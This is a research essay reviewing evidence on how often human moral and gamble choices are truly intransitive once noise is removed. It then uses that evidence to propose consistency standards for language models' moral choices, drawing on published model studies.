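The high-certainty model may need more than 20 showings. Suppose a person follows a ranking 95% of the time on each of the 21 pairs, which is above the 90% threshold. With 20 showings of each pair, the chance that the observed proportion reaches 90% on every pair is only 19%. A statistical test can allow for this sampling variation, but will then have trouble distinguishing a person who follows the ranking 95% of the time from one who does so 85% of the time.

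Long surveys also undermine the assumptions behind the tests. If researchers ask everything in one sitting, people may tire or start using a simpler rule. If they spread the questions over weeks, people may change their minds, so the choice probabilities won't stay fixed. Moral questions are also easier to remember than gambles. Few people will recall what they chose between a 29% chance of $500 and a 32% chance of $475, but many will recall whether they thought a mother should smother her crying baby. Someone who repeats remembered answers will seem to have a lower error rate than they really do, and a cycle that began as an error will recur and look like true intransitivity.

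Researchers can shorten the survey to 60 questions by studying a single triad and showing each pair 20 times, but they have to guess in advance which three options might produce a cycle. The group version of the true-and-error model needs many people instead of many repetitions, and it is the only method in the table that covers all 21 pairs in an ordinary session, at about 15 minutes for two passes. With 200 participants and the error rates in the earlier example, about seven people would repeat the same cycle on a given triad if 5% had a cyclic preference, compared with one or two if nobody did. Researchers could then estimate how common true cycles are, but two passes wouldn't be enough to tell confidently which of the seven had one.

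## How much human intransitivity remains after noise is removed

Present evidence suggests that little human intransitivity remains after noise is removed. The most direct test of moral choices covered 28 people and found nobody whose answers ruled out transitive preferences. In experiments with gambles designed to provoke cycles, about 1–6% of preference patterns remain cyclic after a correction for error. An estimate for moral surveys has to rely on the gamble experiments because they involved hundreds of people and repeated every question.

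### Seven moral principles, 28 people

In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, Michel Regenwetter and co-authors studied choices between violations of seven moral principles and tested each person's answers separately. Everyone's choices were consistent with both the weak utility model (one ranking, with errors) and the random utility model (a ranking that varies). The high-certainty model, which allows few errors, fit poorly, as expected from the kidney results.

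When the researchers compared the models, the random utility model performed best, which suggests that people are unsure how to rank the principles. People also disagreed widely with one another, although Wasson and colleagues note that most ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad.

Bayesian model selection allows for chance by measuring how well each model predicts the answers. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on Kalenscher and colleagues' *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* (2010), used it to reanalyse that paper's data on choices between five gambles. They compared each model with one that allows any choice probabilities, using the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of how well the two models predict the answers.

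With five options, the weak utility model allows 120 of 1,024 equally large regions of possible choice probabilities, or 11.7%. If someone's answers make it practically certain that their choice probabilities lie in one of those regions, the Bayes factor is 1/0.117, or 8.5, which was the highest value anyone reached for this model. With seven options, the model allows only 0.24% of the possibilities, so the maximum is about 416. Seven options can provide much stronger evidence of transitivity than five if people answer each pair often enough.

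Some of the variation that favoured random utility may also come from treating answers about different acts as repeated answers to the same pair. Wasson and colleagues cite the human study as an example of research that pools answers across items, conditions or blocks, which suggests that different vignettes stood for the same principle. Someone judging Wasson and colleagues' own vignettes might always think it worse for a professor to give a student a bad grade out of dislike than for a boy to set traps for stray cats, but always think it worse to swerve a car to hit a squirrel than to cheat strangers at cards. Pooled together, these answers put fairness above physical care half the time, so the person would seem undecided between the two principles even though they never wavered over either pair of acts.

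### Trading civilians against soldiers

*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* tested a different kind of moral consistency in a much larger study. 1,745 American adults judged how a country should end a war it was certain to win. Bombing the enemy's civilians would end the war sooner and save soldiers on both sides. The 21 scenarios varied the number of soldiers at risk and the number saved for each civilian killed, and most offered compromises as well as the two extremes.

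Everyone judged all 21 scenarios under two framings. In one, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

The researchers tested the answers against the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which economists use to check whether a series of choices could come from one ranking. The test treats a chosen option as at least as right as every other option in that scenario, and assumes that saving more people is better if nothing else changes. Answers violate the axiom if a chain of these comparisons leads back to its starting point and includes at least one strict improvement.

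Two of the scenarios can produce such a chain. The options here give the millions of civilians spared, followed by the millions of soldiers saved:

| Soldiers saved per civilian killed | Options | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4), (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
| 3.5 | (2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 7) | (2, 0) |

Someone who chose this way would sacrifice every civilian when each death saves two soldiers, but none when each death saves 3.5. The first choice implies that (0, 6) is at least as right as (2, 2), which is better than (2, 0). The second implies that (2, 0) is at least as right as (0, 7), which is better than (0, 6). So (0, 6) would have to be better than itself.

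A person could violate the axiom up to 152 times in 21 scenarios. These are the results for the framing in which neither side had wanted the war, with three groups of simulated respondents for comparison:

| Respondents | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who chose any compromise | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: consistent except for one random mistake | 39% | 76% | 1 |
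| Simulated: each answer copied from a random participant | About 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: random answers | About 0% | 1% | 61 |

Under the other two framings, 77% and 78% of participants had no violations. The overall figures somewhat overstate how consistent people are, because 367 participants gave the same extreme answer every time and so could not violate the axiom. But most of those who compromised had no violations either.

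Occasional mistakes could explain the transitivity violations. If half the participants had made one random mistake and the other half none, about 70% would have had no violations, close to the 71% observed. That is roughly one mistake in 40 judgments. But nobody judged the same scenario twice under the same framing, so the true error rate is unknown.

Most participants (78%) changed some of their judgments between framings, and 92% of those who did had seven or fewer violations within each framing. Pooling the two framings would have produced contradictions for people who followed a consistent ranking within each one.

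These results are weaker evidence against cycles than they appear, because the options differed only in civilians and soldiers. With two goods and straight-line trade-offs, whenever choices form a longer cycle, two of them also contradict each other directly, so testing the axiom detects nothing that comparing choices two at a time would miss. The five-year rule for kidneys creates a cycle because the respondent switches from one feature to another between pairs. People have little opportunity to do that when they pick a point on a line between civilians and soldiers.

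### Gambles designed to produce cycles

Tversky designed his 1969 experiment around that kind of switching. His five gambles ran from a 29% chance of $5.00 to a 46% chance of $4.00, and each step lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by about four percentage points. He expected some people to ignore the small differences in odds between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to go by the odds when comparing the first and last gambles. He pretested 18 students and kept the eight whose answers looked intransitive. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) counts four of those eight as then showing the predicted cycle among the first, third and fifth gambles.

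Statisticians have since drawn different conclusions from Tversky's data. Iverson and Falmagne (1985) found no need to reject transitivity once they allowed each participant a different ranking. Iverson, Myung and Karabatsos (2006) found that the choices violated the majority rule behind the weak utility model, while Regenwetter and others found that they satisfied the triangle inequality. The last two findings are compatible, because a person whose ranking shifts from day to day can produce both.

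Birnbaum and Gutierrez gave the same gambles to 1,405 people and showed each pair twice. They also applied Tversky's lenient criterion, under which people count as intransitive if they usually choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles but prefer the gamble with the best odds to the one with the largest prize.

| How people saw the odds | People | Intransitive by Tversky's criterion | Gave the same cycle twice | Estimated true cycles |
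|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, original prizes | 417 | 8% | 10 people | 5% |
| Numbers, prizes 100 times larger | 327 | 9% | 2 people | 1% |
| Pie charts, students | 321 | 12% | 8 people | 4% |
| Pie charts, online volunteers | 340 | 24% | 8 people | 1% with percentages printed, 6% without |

The last two columns concern the first, third and fifth gambles. Only five of the 417 people and one of the 327 repeated the cycle Tversky predicted, and the same number in each group repeated the opposite cycle. The 5% in the first row is probably too high, because it was calculated as if everyone were equally noisy. When the researchers allowed less reliable people to have higher error rates, the estimate fell to 3%.

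Cycles were most common among people who, like Tversky's participants, saw pie charts without percentages. Birnbaum and Gutierrez suspect that these people could not see the difference between two similar slices and treated them as equal. A cycle produced this way would recur every time, even though it would result more from the limits of people's eyesight than from their values.

Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, used sets of three gambles that had already produced more cycles than others in earlier research. A marble drawn from an urn decides the prize, and the three colours are equally likely:

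| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | $12 | $12 | $2 |
| Gamble Y | $8 | $8 | $8 |
| Gamble Z | $20 | $4 | $4 |

Gamble X pays more than Y on two colours, Y pays more than Z on two, and Z pays more than X on two. Anyone who always takes the gamble that pays better on the greater number of colours will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. A respondent who gives the kidney to whichever patient is better on more features could also choose in a cycle.

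The experiment had four such sets, and 220 students answered every question four times, twice in each of two blocks. Another 40 students answered so inconsistently that Birnbaum analysed them separately. The 220 gave matching answers within a block 84% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 9%. If all pairs were equally hard, that error rate alone would turn about 8% of triads into cycles.

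The observed rate of cycles was barely higher. Across all people, sets and blocks, there were 1,760 pairs of passes through a triad. Cycles appeared in 8.8% of the first passes and 8.5% of the second. At that error rate, noise alone should have produced the same cycle on both passes about ten times, but it happened 41 times. Birnbaum estimates that about 3% of preference patterns were truly cyclic, and concedes that a sceptic might think this too small to build a theory on. On these figures, roughly a quarter of the cycles on a single pass reflected real intransitivity.

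Even some of that quarter may reflect consistent mistakes. In the same experiment, people chose between a certain $8 and a gamble that paid $8, $9 or $10. The gamble could not pay less, yet an estimated 18% systematically chose the certain $8. Birnbaum thinks some people were looking for the safe option without comparing the prizes. Repeating the question doesn't remove such a habit, so the true-and-error model counts it as a preference.

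Cyclic patterns can make up a low share of responses even when more than a few people show one at some point. In Birnbaum's earlier experiment with 22 people, one person's choices often followed the cycle that comes from counting colours. Six others were intransitive at least part of the time in at least one set of gambles. These seven were about a third of the participants, although most of them were transitive most of the time.

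The highest figures come from the brain-scanner study in the previous section. Kalenscher and colleagues, who ran the study, had used their own index to class 18 of the 30 participants as intransitive. Brown and colleagues found that a transitive model best described 14 people and a model that allows cycles best described seven, while the other nine were unclear. The Bayes factors they list show strong evidence against both the weak utility and the random utility model for eight people.

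Eight in 30 is far more than 3%, and differences in method may explain part of the gap. Brown and colleagues used each person's choice proportions, which combine choices from sessions or moods in which the person may have ranked the gambles differently. With five gambles, a shifting ranking could make one model fail on one triad while uneven errors made the other model fail on another triad. But response times from this experiment also confirmed some of the cycles, so it would be rash to attribute all eight cases to method.

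### Are moral cycles just noise?

In *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, Hanson argues that error is the best explanation for any particular set of moral intuitions that seems intransitive. Hanson thinks this would hold even if the moral truth contained many real cycles, because people perceive moral truth too imprecisely to distinguish real cycles from accidental ones.

The gamble experiments support the first part of this argument, since most of the cycles in them were accidental. They count against the second part, because repeating the questions revealed a few stable cycles. But Hanson's "error" includes more than survey noise. A person can hold a mistaken moral intuition for years and give the same answer every time, so repeating a question can show whether a cycle is stable but not whether the person is right.

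A narrower claim is that the cycles in people's moral survey answers are almost all noise, because people are transitive when tested properly. Much of the support comes from *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, which tested only 28 people. If 3% of the population had truly cyclic moral preferences, a sample of 28 would include no such person 43% of the time. Finding none is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate of up to about 10%, or up to about 20% if the test would miss half the people with cyclic preferences. The sample is still large enough to show that most people aren't cyclic, and each participant faced 21 different pairs.

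The test could well miss some intransitivity. Someone who flips a coin for every answer satisfies both successful models, because choosing each option 50% of the time meets the weak utility threshold exactly and fits a random utility model in which every ranking is equally likely. With enough repetitions, Bayesian model selection would even tend to favour random utility for this person. Pure guessing can't explain all the answers, though, since it would not have led most people to put physical harm first and disloyalty last.

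Pooling makes the models even easier to satisfy. If a person made cyclic choices on one set of vignettes and followed a ranking on another, the combined proportions could fit both models, as they did for the kidney respondent who used the five-year rule in nine of 20 sessions. Wasson and colleagues point out that averaging can make choices fit the random utility model but can never stop them from fitting it. It can do either with the weak utility model.

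One-sentence vignettes are also unlikely to provoke cycles. Tversky's gambles and the five-year rule both depend on a feature that changes in small steps, so that people ignore a difference of one step but notice a difference of two. A vignette about a cruel boy or a disloyal coach has no such steps. The vignettes that Wasson and colleagues matched for severity still differed by up to about one point on a five-point scale, which would make some of the comparisons easy. Philosophers who defend real moral cycles, such as Temkin, rely on long series of cases that each differ slightly from the last, and neither moral study used such a series.

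Even gambles built to provoke cycles produced few real ones, but the result depends on how people decide. Some people use a lexicographic strategy, going through the features in order of importance until one settles the matter. In *Measurements of Rationality*, only 40% of those who did this respected transitivity, though some of the other 60% may have made errors. Some of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees also decided hard cases on one feature, so people could use such strategies more often in a moral survey with many features than when choosing between gambles that each have one prize and one probability.

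"Consistent with transitivity" means only that the data did not rule transitivity out. Model selection can provide positive support for a model, but all three models in the moral study were transitive, and finding the best of them does not by itself show that a cyclic model would have done worse. Brown and colleagues included models that allow cycles, and one of these was the best model for four of their 30 participants. A good fit also does not show that people consult a ranking when they choose. *Transitivity, contextuality and decision making* argues that theorists adopted such scales largely for mathematical convenience, and that it is far from clear that people or animals use them.

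Each of these tests also uses only one question format. Landy and colleagues and Lemli and Landy found reversals between types of question. These reversals are systematic, so noise does not explain them, and a person could show them while giving transitive answers throughout a pairwise survey.

### The best estimate

For a typical triad in a moral survey, the best estimate is that about 3% of people's preference patterns are truly cyclic, with a plausible range of zero to 10%. The 3% comes from gambles chosen because they produce cycles, so the figure for ordinary vignettes may well be lower. The upper limit comes from the 28 people in the moral study and assumes that the test would have detected anyone with a cyclic preference. Neither figure covers surveys like the kidney ones, whose features come in graded amounts. The rate in those surveys could be higher if many respondents use something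 like the five-year rule.

More people will have a real cycle somewhere than on any one triad, because seven options contain 35 triads and preferences can change between sessions. Birnbaum's experiment with 22 people suggests that the share with at least one real cycle could reach a third when the options tend to produce cycles and researchers test people for long enough.

The share of cycles in a one-pass survey that are accidental depends mostly on how hard the questions are. Suppose 3% of triads are truly cyclic. If people give the wrong answer 14% of the time on every pair, as on the hardest kidney items, about 14% of triads will appear cyclic, and six in seven of those cycles will be noise. If the error rate is only 1%, about 4% of triads will appear cyclic, and a quarter of those cycles will be noise.

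## The standard a language model should meet

On the same questions, a language model should reverse its moral choices no more often than attentive people do. Apart from the few real cycles that people also have, its choices should form cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) no more often than its rate of reversals would produce. Nobody seems to have given people and models the same test, but Wasson and colleagues asked five models suitable questions. The models' leanings formed a cycle on about 2% of triads, close to the best estimate for people.

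### What counts as a retest for a model

When people see a kidney item for the second time, their attention has shifted and the researchers have shuffled the layout. Researchers can retest a model in several ways, each of which imitates only part of this:

| Way of retesting a model | What changes | Nearest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Sample another answer to the same prompt | Only the random draw | Momentary wavering |
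| Swap the two options | Their position | Favouring the patient on the left |
| Reword the question | The wording | Misreading, or being swayed by a phrase |
| Read the answer probabilities | Nothing | Asking someone thousands of times at the same moment |
| Query a later version | The model itself | A change of mind, or a different person |

A model's answers also vary for different reasons than a person's, which can change with mood and tiredness. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, traces differences between runs of the same prompt to random sampling, rounding in the computer's arithmetic and unannounced updates by the provider.

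Researchers control much of the randomness through a setting called temperature, which works like the scale parameter in fatigue research. A model that picks one option 80% of the time at a temperature of 1 will pick it 97% of the time at 0.4. Its reversal rate falls from 32% to 6%, although its underlying preference hasn't changed. Lowering the temperature doesn't remove a cycle, however. If a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 60% of the time each, it will make each of those choices almost every time at a temperature near zero.

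Resampling alone is too easy a retest to compare with the kidney studies. Suppose a model chooses patient A 95% of the time when A comes first and 75% of the time when A comes second. Resampling with A always first gives a reversal rate of 9.5%. If the researcher randomizes the order each time the pair is shown, as Keswani and colleagues did with people, the rate is 25.5%.

A model doesn't tire if the researcher asks each question in a fresh conversation, because the 126th question is then asked under the same conditions as the first. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) suggests that models also avoid the noise that inattention and passing moods add to human questionnaires, and reports an average internal consistency of 0.87 for models' answers and 0.75 for people's. In one long conversation, however, the model can see its earlier answers and repeat them, much as a person might from memory.

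### How steady models' moral answers are

Models look steadier than people when researchers only rerun the same prompt. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask who is to blame. Each model judged every conflict three times at a temperature of 0.4. The three verdicts were not all the same in 4% of cases for GPT-4.1, the steadiest model, and 13% for DeepSeek V3, the least steady. Two runs of the same model would therefore differ in about 3–9% of cases.

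People reversed 14% of their judgments on sacrificial dilemmas and 17–20% on hard kidney items. But the forum cases were probably easier than these. The models blamed the other person in more than half of their verdicts, and those verdicts rarely changed when the researchers altered the story.

Changes of wording and format had larger effects:

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Trivial edits, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
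| Retelling the story from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the system message | 22.5% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the effect of trivial edits largely to noise, since the three runs of an unedited story failed to match in 8.3% of cases on average. But this figure overstates the noise in the edited stories' results, because three runs have three chances to produce an odd verdict, and the researchers compared only one verdict per edited story with the usual one. Noise alone would change roughly 3–6% of those verdicts, so trivial edits probably have a small effect of their own.

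On ambiguous moral choices, swap-test results are closer to the human figures. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that reversing the order of the options changed 14.3% of one model's verdicts, and that reinforcement learning on moral arguments cut this to 6.6%.

Few studies have measured people and models on the same task. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality to 17 models and 150 Americans, then repeated them with reworded questions. Most models' consistency fell within the human range. That range excluded only statistical outliers, so a model could be less consistent than nearly every participant and still fall inside it. Participants answered both versions in one session and may have remembered some answers, which would make the comparison stricter for the models.

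The models did much worse when Jung and colleagues reversed the answer scale, so that it ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". One small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. The researchers didn't try this on their human participants, relying on earlier evidence that reversing the scale has little effect on people.

Other consistency figures are harder to compare with a reversal rate. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations answered healthcare questions ten times each, and the typical configuration gave its most common rating 63–84% of the time, depending on the question. The ratings were on five-point and seven-point scales, where a change of one point counts as a different answer. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations of at least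 0.965 between runs, which means the differences between models persisted, but individual answers could still have changed.

### Five models and seven moral principles

Wasson and colleagues queried their five models between January and April 2026. Six sets of vignettes in two presentation orders gave 12 choice sets of 21 pairs for each model, or 60 choice sets in all. They needed the answer probabilities, so they couldn't use models for which these aren't available, such as Anthropic's Claude.

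The last column counts the cycles in the study's published list of violations. A triad is a cycle if the more probable answers to its three pairs pick A over B, B over C, and C over A.

| Model | Sets fitting weak utility | Sets fitting high certainty | Sets fitting random utility | Cycles among 420 triads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 | 2 (0.5%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 | 5 | 4 (1.0%) |
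| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 | 3 | 9 (2.1%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 | 0 | 10 (2.4%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 | 0 | 14 (3.3%) |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 | 39 of 2,100 (1.9%) |

Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models' rankings were partial and unstable. That is fair at the level of whole sets, since 24 of the 60 sets didn't fit any one ranking. But one cycle is enough to fail a set, and 15 of those 24 had only one. About 98% of the models' triads were transitive. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports similar figures, between 95.7% and 100%, for models' economic choices.

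The random utility model doesn't allow for mistakes, which probably contributed to its low count. With choice probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.99, for example, the triangle inequality gives 1 + 1 − 0.99 = 1.01, just over its limit of 1. At least three of the eight sets that met the high-certainty threshold failed this test, including the only one from Llama 4.

One cycle seems unlikely to be accidental, because GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both produced it in both presentation orders. It involves three vignettes: a staff member interrupting the mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general saying he would never buy an American product. Rewording the vignettes would show whether the cycle depends on their exact phrasing.

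All five models ran with reasoning switched off, because researchers can't read comparable probabilities after a model has reasoned. Newer models have since come out. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that models allowed to reason first passed more tests of transitivity and of swapped options. But some of the moral questions were easy, such as a triad comparing a lie that saves a life, a truth that costs a life and a silence that costs a life.

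Reasoning may improve consistency less on close calls. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that four reasoning models changed 19.4% of their verdicts, not far below the 22–28% that ordinary models changed when only the prompt's structure differed.

### What swapping the order did

Swapping the two situations changed the ranking, or the list of cycles, in 26 of 30 cases (five models with six sets of vignettes each). One changed answer among 21 is enough to cause this, so the result is less bad than it sounds. A person who errs on 14% of answers would give the same 21 answers twice only 0.3% of the time. Someone who errs on 1% would still change at least one answer about a third of the time.

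GPT-5.2 changed very little between the two orders. In the five vignette sets where it had a ranking in both, 4 of its 105 leanings switched sides. DeepSeek had rankings in both orders for four sets, and 9 of its 84 leanings switched.

Llama 4, Gemini and Grok show a strange pattern that someone should check against the raw data. In the original order, every ranking put physical harm among the two worst violations. In the swapped order, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek still did so, but all eight rankings from the other three models put physical harm among the three least bad violations and disloyalty among the three worst. In each of the five cases where one of these three models had a ranking in both orders, 17–20 of the 21 leanings were reversed.

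These three models' original rankings vary with the vignettes and resemble GPT-5.2's. A habit of picking whichever situation comes first would also reverse the answers, but it would make the rankings follow the order in which the survey listed the vignettes, whatever they described. A scoring mistake that matched the three models' swapped answers to the wrong vignettes could explain the pattern. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to test because the data are public.

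Such a mistake wouldn't change how many sets fitted each model of choice, because reversing every answer reverses the ranking without creating a cycle. But it would change the result when researchers average the two orders.

### Comparing the models with people

In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, all 28 people's choices between violations of the same principles fitted both the weak utility model and the random utility model. This result isn't directly comparable with the other study's 36 of 60 and 13 of 60, because the two studies applied different tests.

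The human test allowed for chance, which the model test did not need to do. A language model that chooses x over y and y over z 80% of the time, but x over z only 49% of the time, fails the weak utility model. A person with the same probabilities would pass almost any practical test, because it would take about 15,000 showings of x and z to tell 49% from 50% reliably.

The human study also pooled answers about different vignettes. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both weak utility and random utility, and only Llama 4 failed. The closer comparison is therefore four of five models against 28 of 28 people, a small difference that could easily be chance. If exactly one of 33 similar respondents failed, that respondent would be one of the five models 15% of the time.

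Pooling answers makes both groups look better than they are. Wasson and colleagues call the pooled rankings an artifact of averaging. DeepSeek's and Grok's pooled rankings match none of the rankings from each model's 12 separate sets, although GPT-5.2's pooled ranking is identical to its ranking for the fourth set of vignettes in both orders. Averaging opposite answers also pulls probabilities towards 50%, which may explain why Gemini's pooled answers fit random utility when its answers in each of the 12 sets did not.

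A like-for-like test would give people and models the same 21 pairs from one set of vignettes, in the same words. Each pair would appear 20 times, 10 in each order. Researchers would sample 20 answers per pair from the model instead of reading exact probabilities, then apply the same statistical test to both groups. They could do part of this now by drawing simulated answers from the 60 published sets of probabilities. Testing people would be harder because each person would have to answer 420 questions.

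A model would still differ from human respondents in two ways. First, its answers to fresh queries are independent of each other, while Regenwetter and Birnbaum dispute whether people's repeated answers are. But fresh queries leave no session in which a preference could persist, so researchers can't look at whole sessions to find a cycle that the model follows only some of the time. Second, 200 runs of one model amount to one respondent asked 200 times, so they can't stand in for 200 people.

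### What a human baseline should include

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, has a useful section on human baselines. Under the standard, evaluators should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the test conditions and any differences from the model's test. If they summarise the human results with something other than the mean or the measure used for the model, they should briefly justify the choice. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why.

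A survey about cycles needs a few more details:

- The reversal rate on each repeated item, with the number of showings and the time between them.
- Results before and after exclusions, with no exclusions for inconsistency on the items that measure it.
- The steps taken to keep out answers written by AI.
- The spread between people, since a model could be steadier than the average person and less steady than most.

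The same questions may also be harder for one group than for the other. Lin argues that researchers can't interpret differences between people's and models' average scores until they have shown that the test measures the same thing in both. Here, the vignettes were matched using people's severity ratings. A model may see a large difference in severity between two violations that people find almost equally bad. It would then produce fewer accidental cycles, even if it were no more rational than people. Researchers should therefore estimate noise separately for each group.

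### Four possible standards

Suppose people and a language model answer the same 21 pairs, all equally hard. On a single pass, people make cyclic choices (A over B, B over C, but C over A) on 12% of triads, and they reverse 20% of their answers when pairs are repeated. Correcting for that noise leaves 3% of triads truly cyclic. A group of rested, attentive people reverses 12% of repeated answers and makes cyclic choices on 8% of triads.

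The model reverses 6% of its answers when the researcher shuffles the order, and averages cycles on 7% of triads over 100 passes. Its reversals predict cycles on half of 6%, or 3%, of triads. To find the share c of triads that are truly cyclic, the researcher solves:

(1 − c) × 3% + c × 91% = 7%

At the model's error rate, a truly cyclic triad would still come out as a cycle 91% of the time. The answer is about 4.5%.

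| Standard | Limit | The model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw human cycle rate | 12% | 7% | Meets it |
| Human rate after removing noise | 3% | 4.5% | Misses it |
| Rate of rested, attentive people | 8% | 7% | Meets it |
| Rate predicted by the model's own reversals | 3% | 7% | Misses it |

The raw human rate is the easiest to measure, and it is realistic because a hospital that asked a panel of people instead of a model would get their lapses along with their values. But the rate depends on how long the survey was, who took it and how many of them clicked at random. A researcher can also lower the model's cycle rate by changing its settings. If all of the invented model's reversals come from random sampling, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.4 cuts its cycle rate from 7% to about 4.6% without removing its real cycles.

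Removing the noise from both the human and model figures compares preferences with preferences, which is closer to what people mean when they ask whether a model is rational. But the human figure is so uncertain, with a plausible range of zero to 10%, that nobody could say a model at 4.5% is worse than people. The five real models, at 1.9%, would also meet this standard, although people's true rate on the same vignettes may be lower than 3%.

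Comparing models with rested, attentive people seems fair because models don't get bored or distracted. But nobody has measured how consistently such people answer moral surveys, and selecting them by their consistency would make the result circular. They may not be much more consistent than respondents overall, since the evidence for fatigue is weak and careful people still change their answers on close calls. Where the model would advise professionals, those professionals may be the better comparison group.

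A standard based on the model's own reversals needs no human data and adjusts to which questions are difficult for the model. It is close in spirit to the approach of Wasson and colleagues, who ask whether a model's choices have any structure and deliberately leave out the human benchmark. Used alone, however, this standard would pass a model that chose at random, because that model would exactly meet its predicted cycle rate of 25%. At a temperature near zero, a single misreading can count as a real cycle because the model never reverses it. The retest therefore has to include swapped and reworded questions.

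A standard that limits both reversals and unexplained cycles avoids the worst of these problems. The coin-flipping model fails because it reverses far more often than attentive people do. The invented model meets the limit on reversals, with a rate of 6% compared with 12% for attentive people. It has slightly more unexplained cycles than the human estimate, but the difference is well within the range of uncertainty, so better human data is needed to judge whether it meets that limit.

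### Whether models should do better than people

There are good reasons to ask for more consistency from a model than from a person. A cycle in one person's preferences affects the few decisions that person makes, while a hospital network using one model would repeat the same cycle everywhere. Suppose the model prefers patient X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. If it compares two of them and then compares the winner with the third, the third patient always gets the kidney. Anyone who sets the order of the comparisons can therefore choose who receives it.

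Wasson and colleagues add that a model can't be weighing one moral value against another if no ranking fits its choices. They suggest the high-certainty model as the target for high-stakes decisions governed by a protocol.

That model's 90% threshold seems wrong for questions without a protocol. People don't meet it either, and when two options are nearly tied, a probability close to 50% may be the most honest answer. A hospital that needs complete consistency would do better to write down a scoring rule than to rely on a model's separate choices, because a scoring rule can't produce a cycle.

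Consistency is also a poor guide to whether the answers are good. A model that always gave the kidney to the patient whose name came first in the alphabet would pass every test of transitivity. The training described in *Consistency Is Not Validity* more than halved the verdicts that changed with the order of the options. Yet when the model was given each party's account of the same conflict, it still agreed with both narrators in 44% of cases, compared with 45% before. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two models graded written answers three times each. The model that repeated its grades more often (97% of the time, compared with 92%) agreed less with human graders.

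### One ranking or several

Some researchers think a single fixed ranking is the wrong goal. Wasson and colleagues cite an argument by Haas and colleagues (2026) that models with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments. The random utility model fits this idea because it allows any mixture of rankings. A standard based on a language model's own reversals does not fit it, because a model that, like the dissertation adviser, switched at random between three rankings could produce cycles on 33% of triads when its reversals predicted only 22%.

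Some models may already draw on more than one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* covers seven models that chose which of two people a runaway car should hit. Random noise around one set of scores couldn't explain their inconsistencies, even with the prompt and the order fixed. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better.

That test considered only noise that would make the widest pair in a triad at least as easy to judge as the other two. Someone who has a single ranking but errs most on the widest pair, as in Birnbaum's example, would fail it, so the result doesn't rule out a single ranking with uneven errors.

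Separate rankings don't necessarily represent separate values. The same method found several rankings in some models' answers about which of two cities is larger. One model placed Denver third among 50 American cities in some of its rankings and 41st in another, which shows confusion about a fact.

Human answers to the car dilemmas also split into three groups. The largest, with 59% of the choices, protected children and pregnant women, and another 26% protected doctors and executives. The remaining 15% matched neither pattern. These answers came from many people, so the split shows disagreement between people, not three rankings within one person. Still, it shows that a model with one consistent ranking can leave out the views of the smaller groups. One of the seven models, Gemma 4 31B, had a single ranking, and it resembled only the majority's.

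Drawing a ranking at random for each question would be a poor way to represent the minority, because two identical patients could get different decisions by chance. A model could instead follow the set of commitments its user or institution had chosen. Researchers could then test each set separately and apply the limits on reversals and unexplained cycles within each one.
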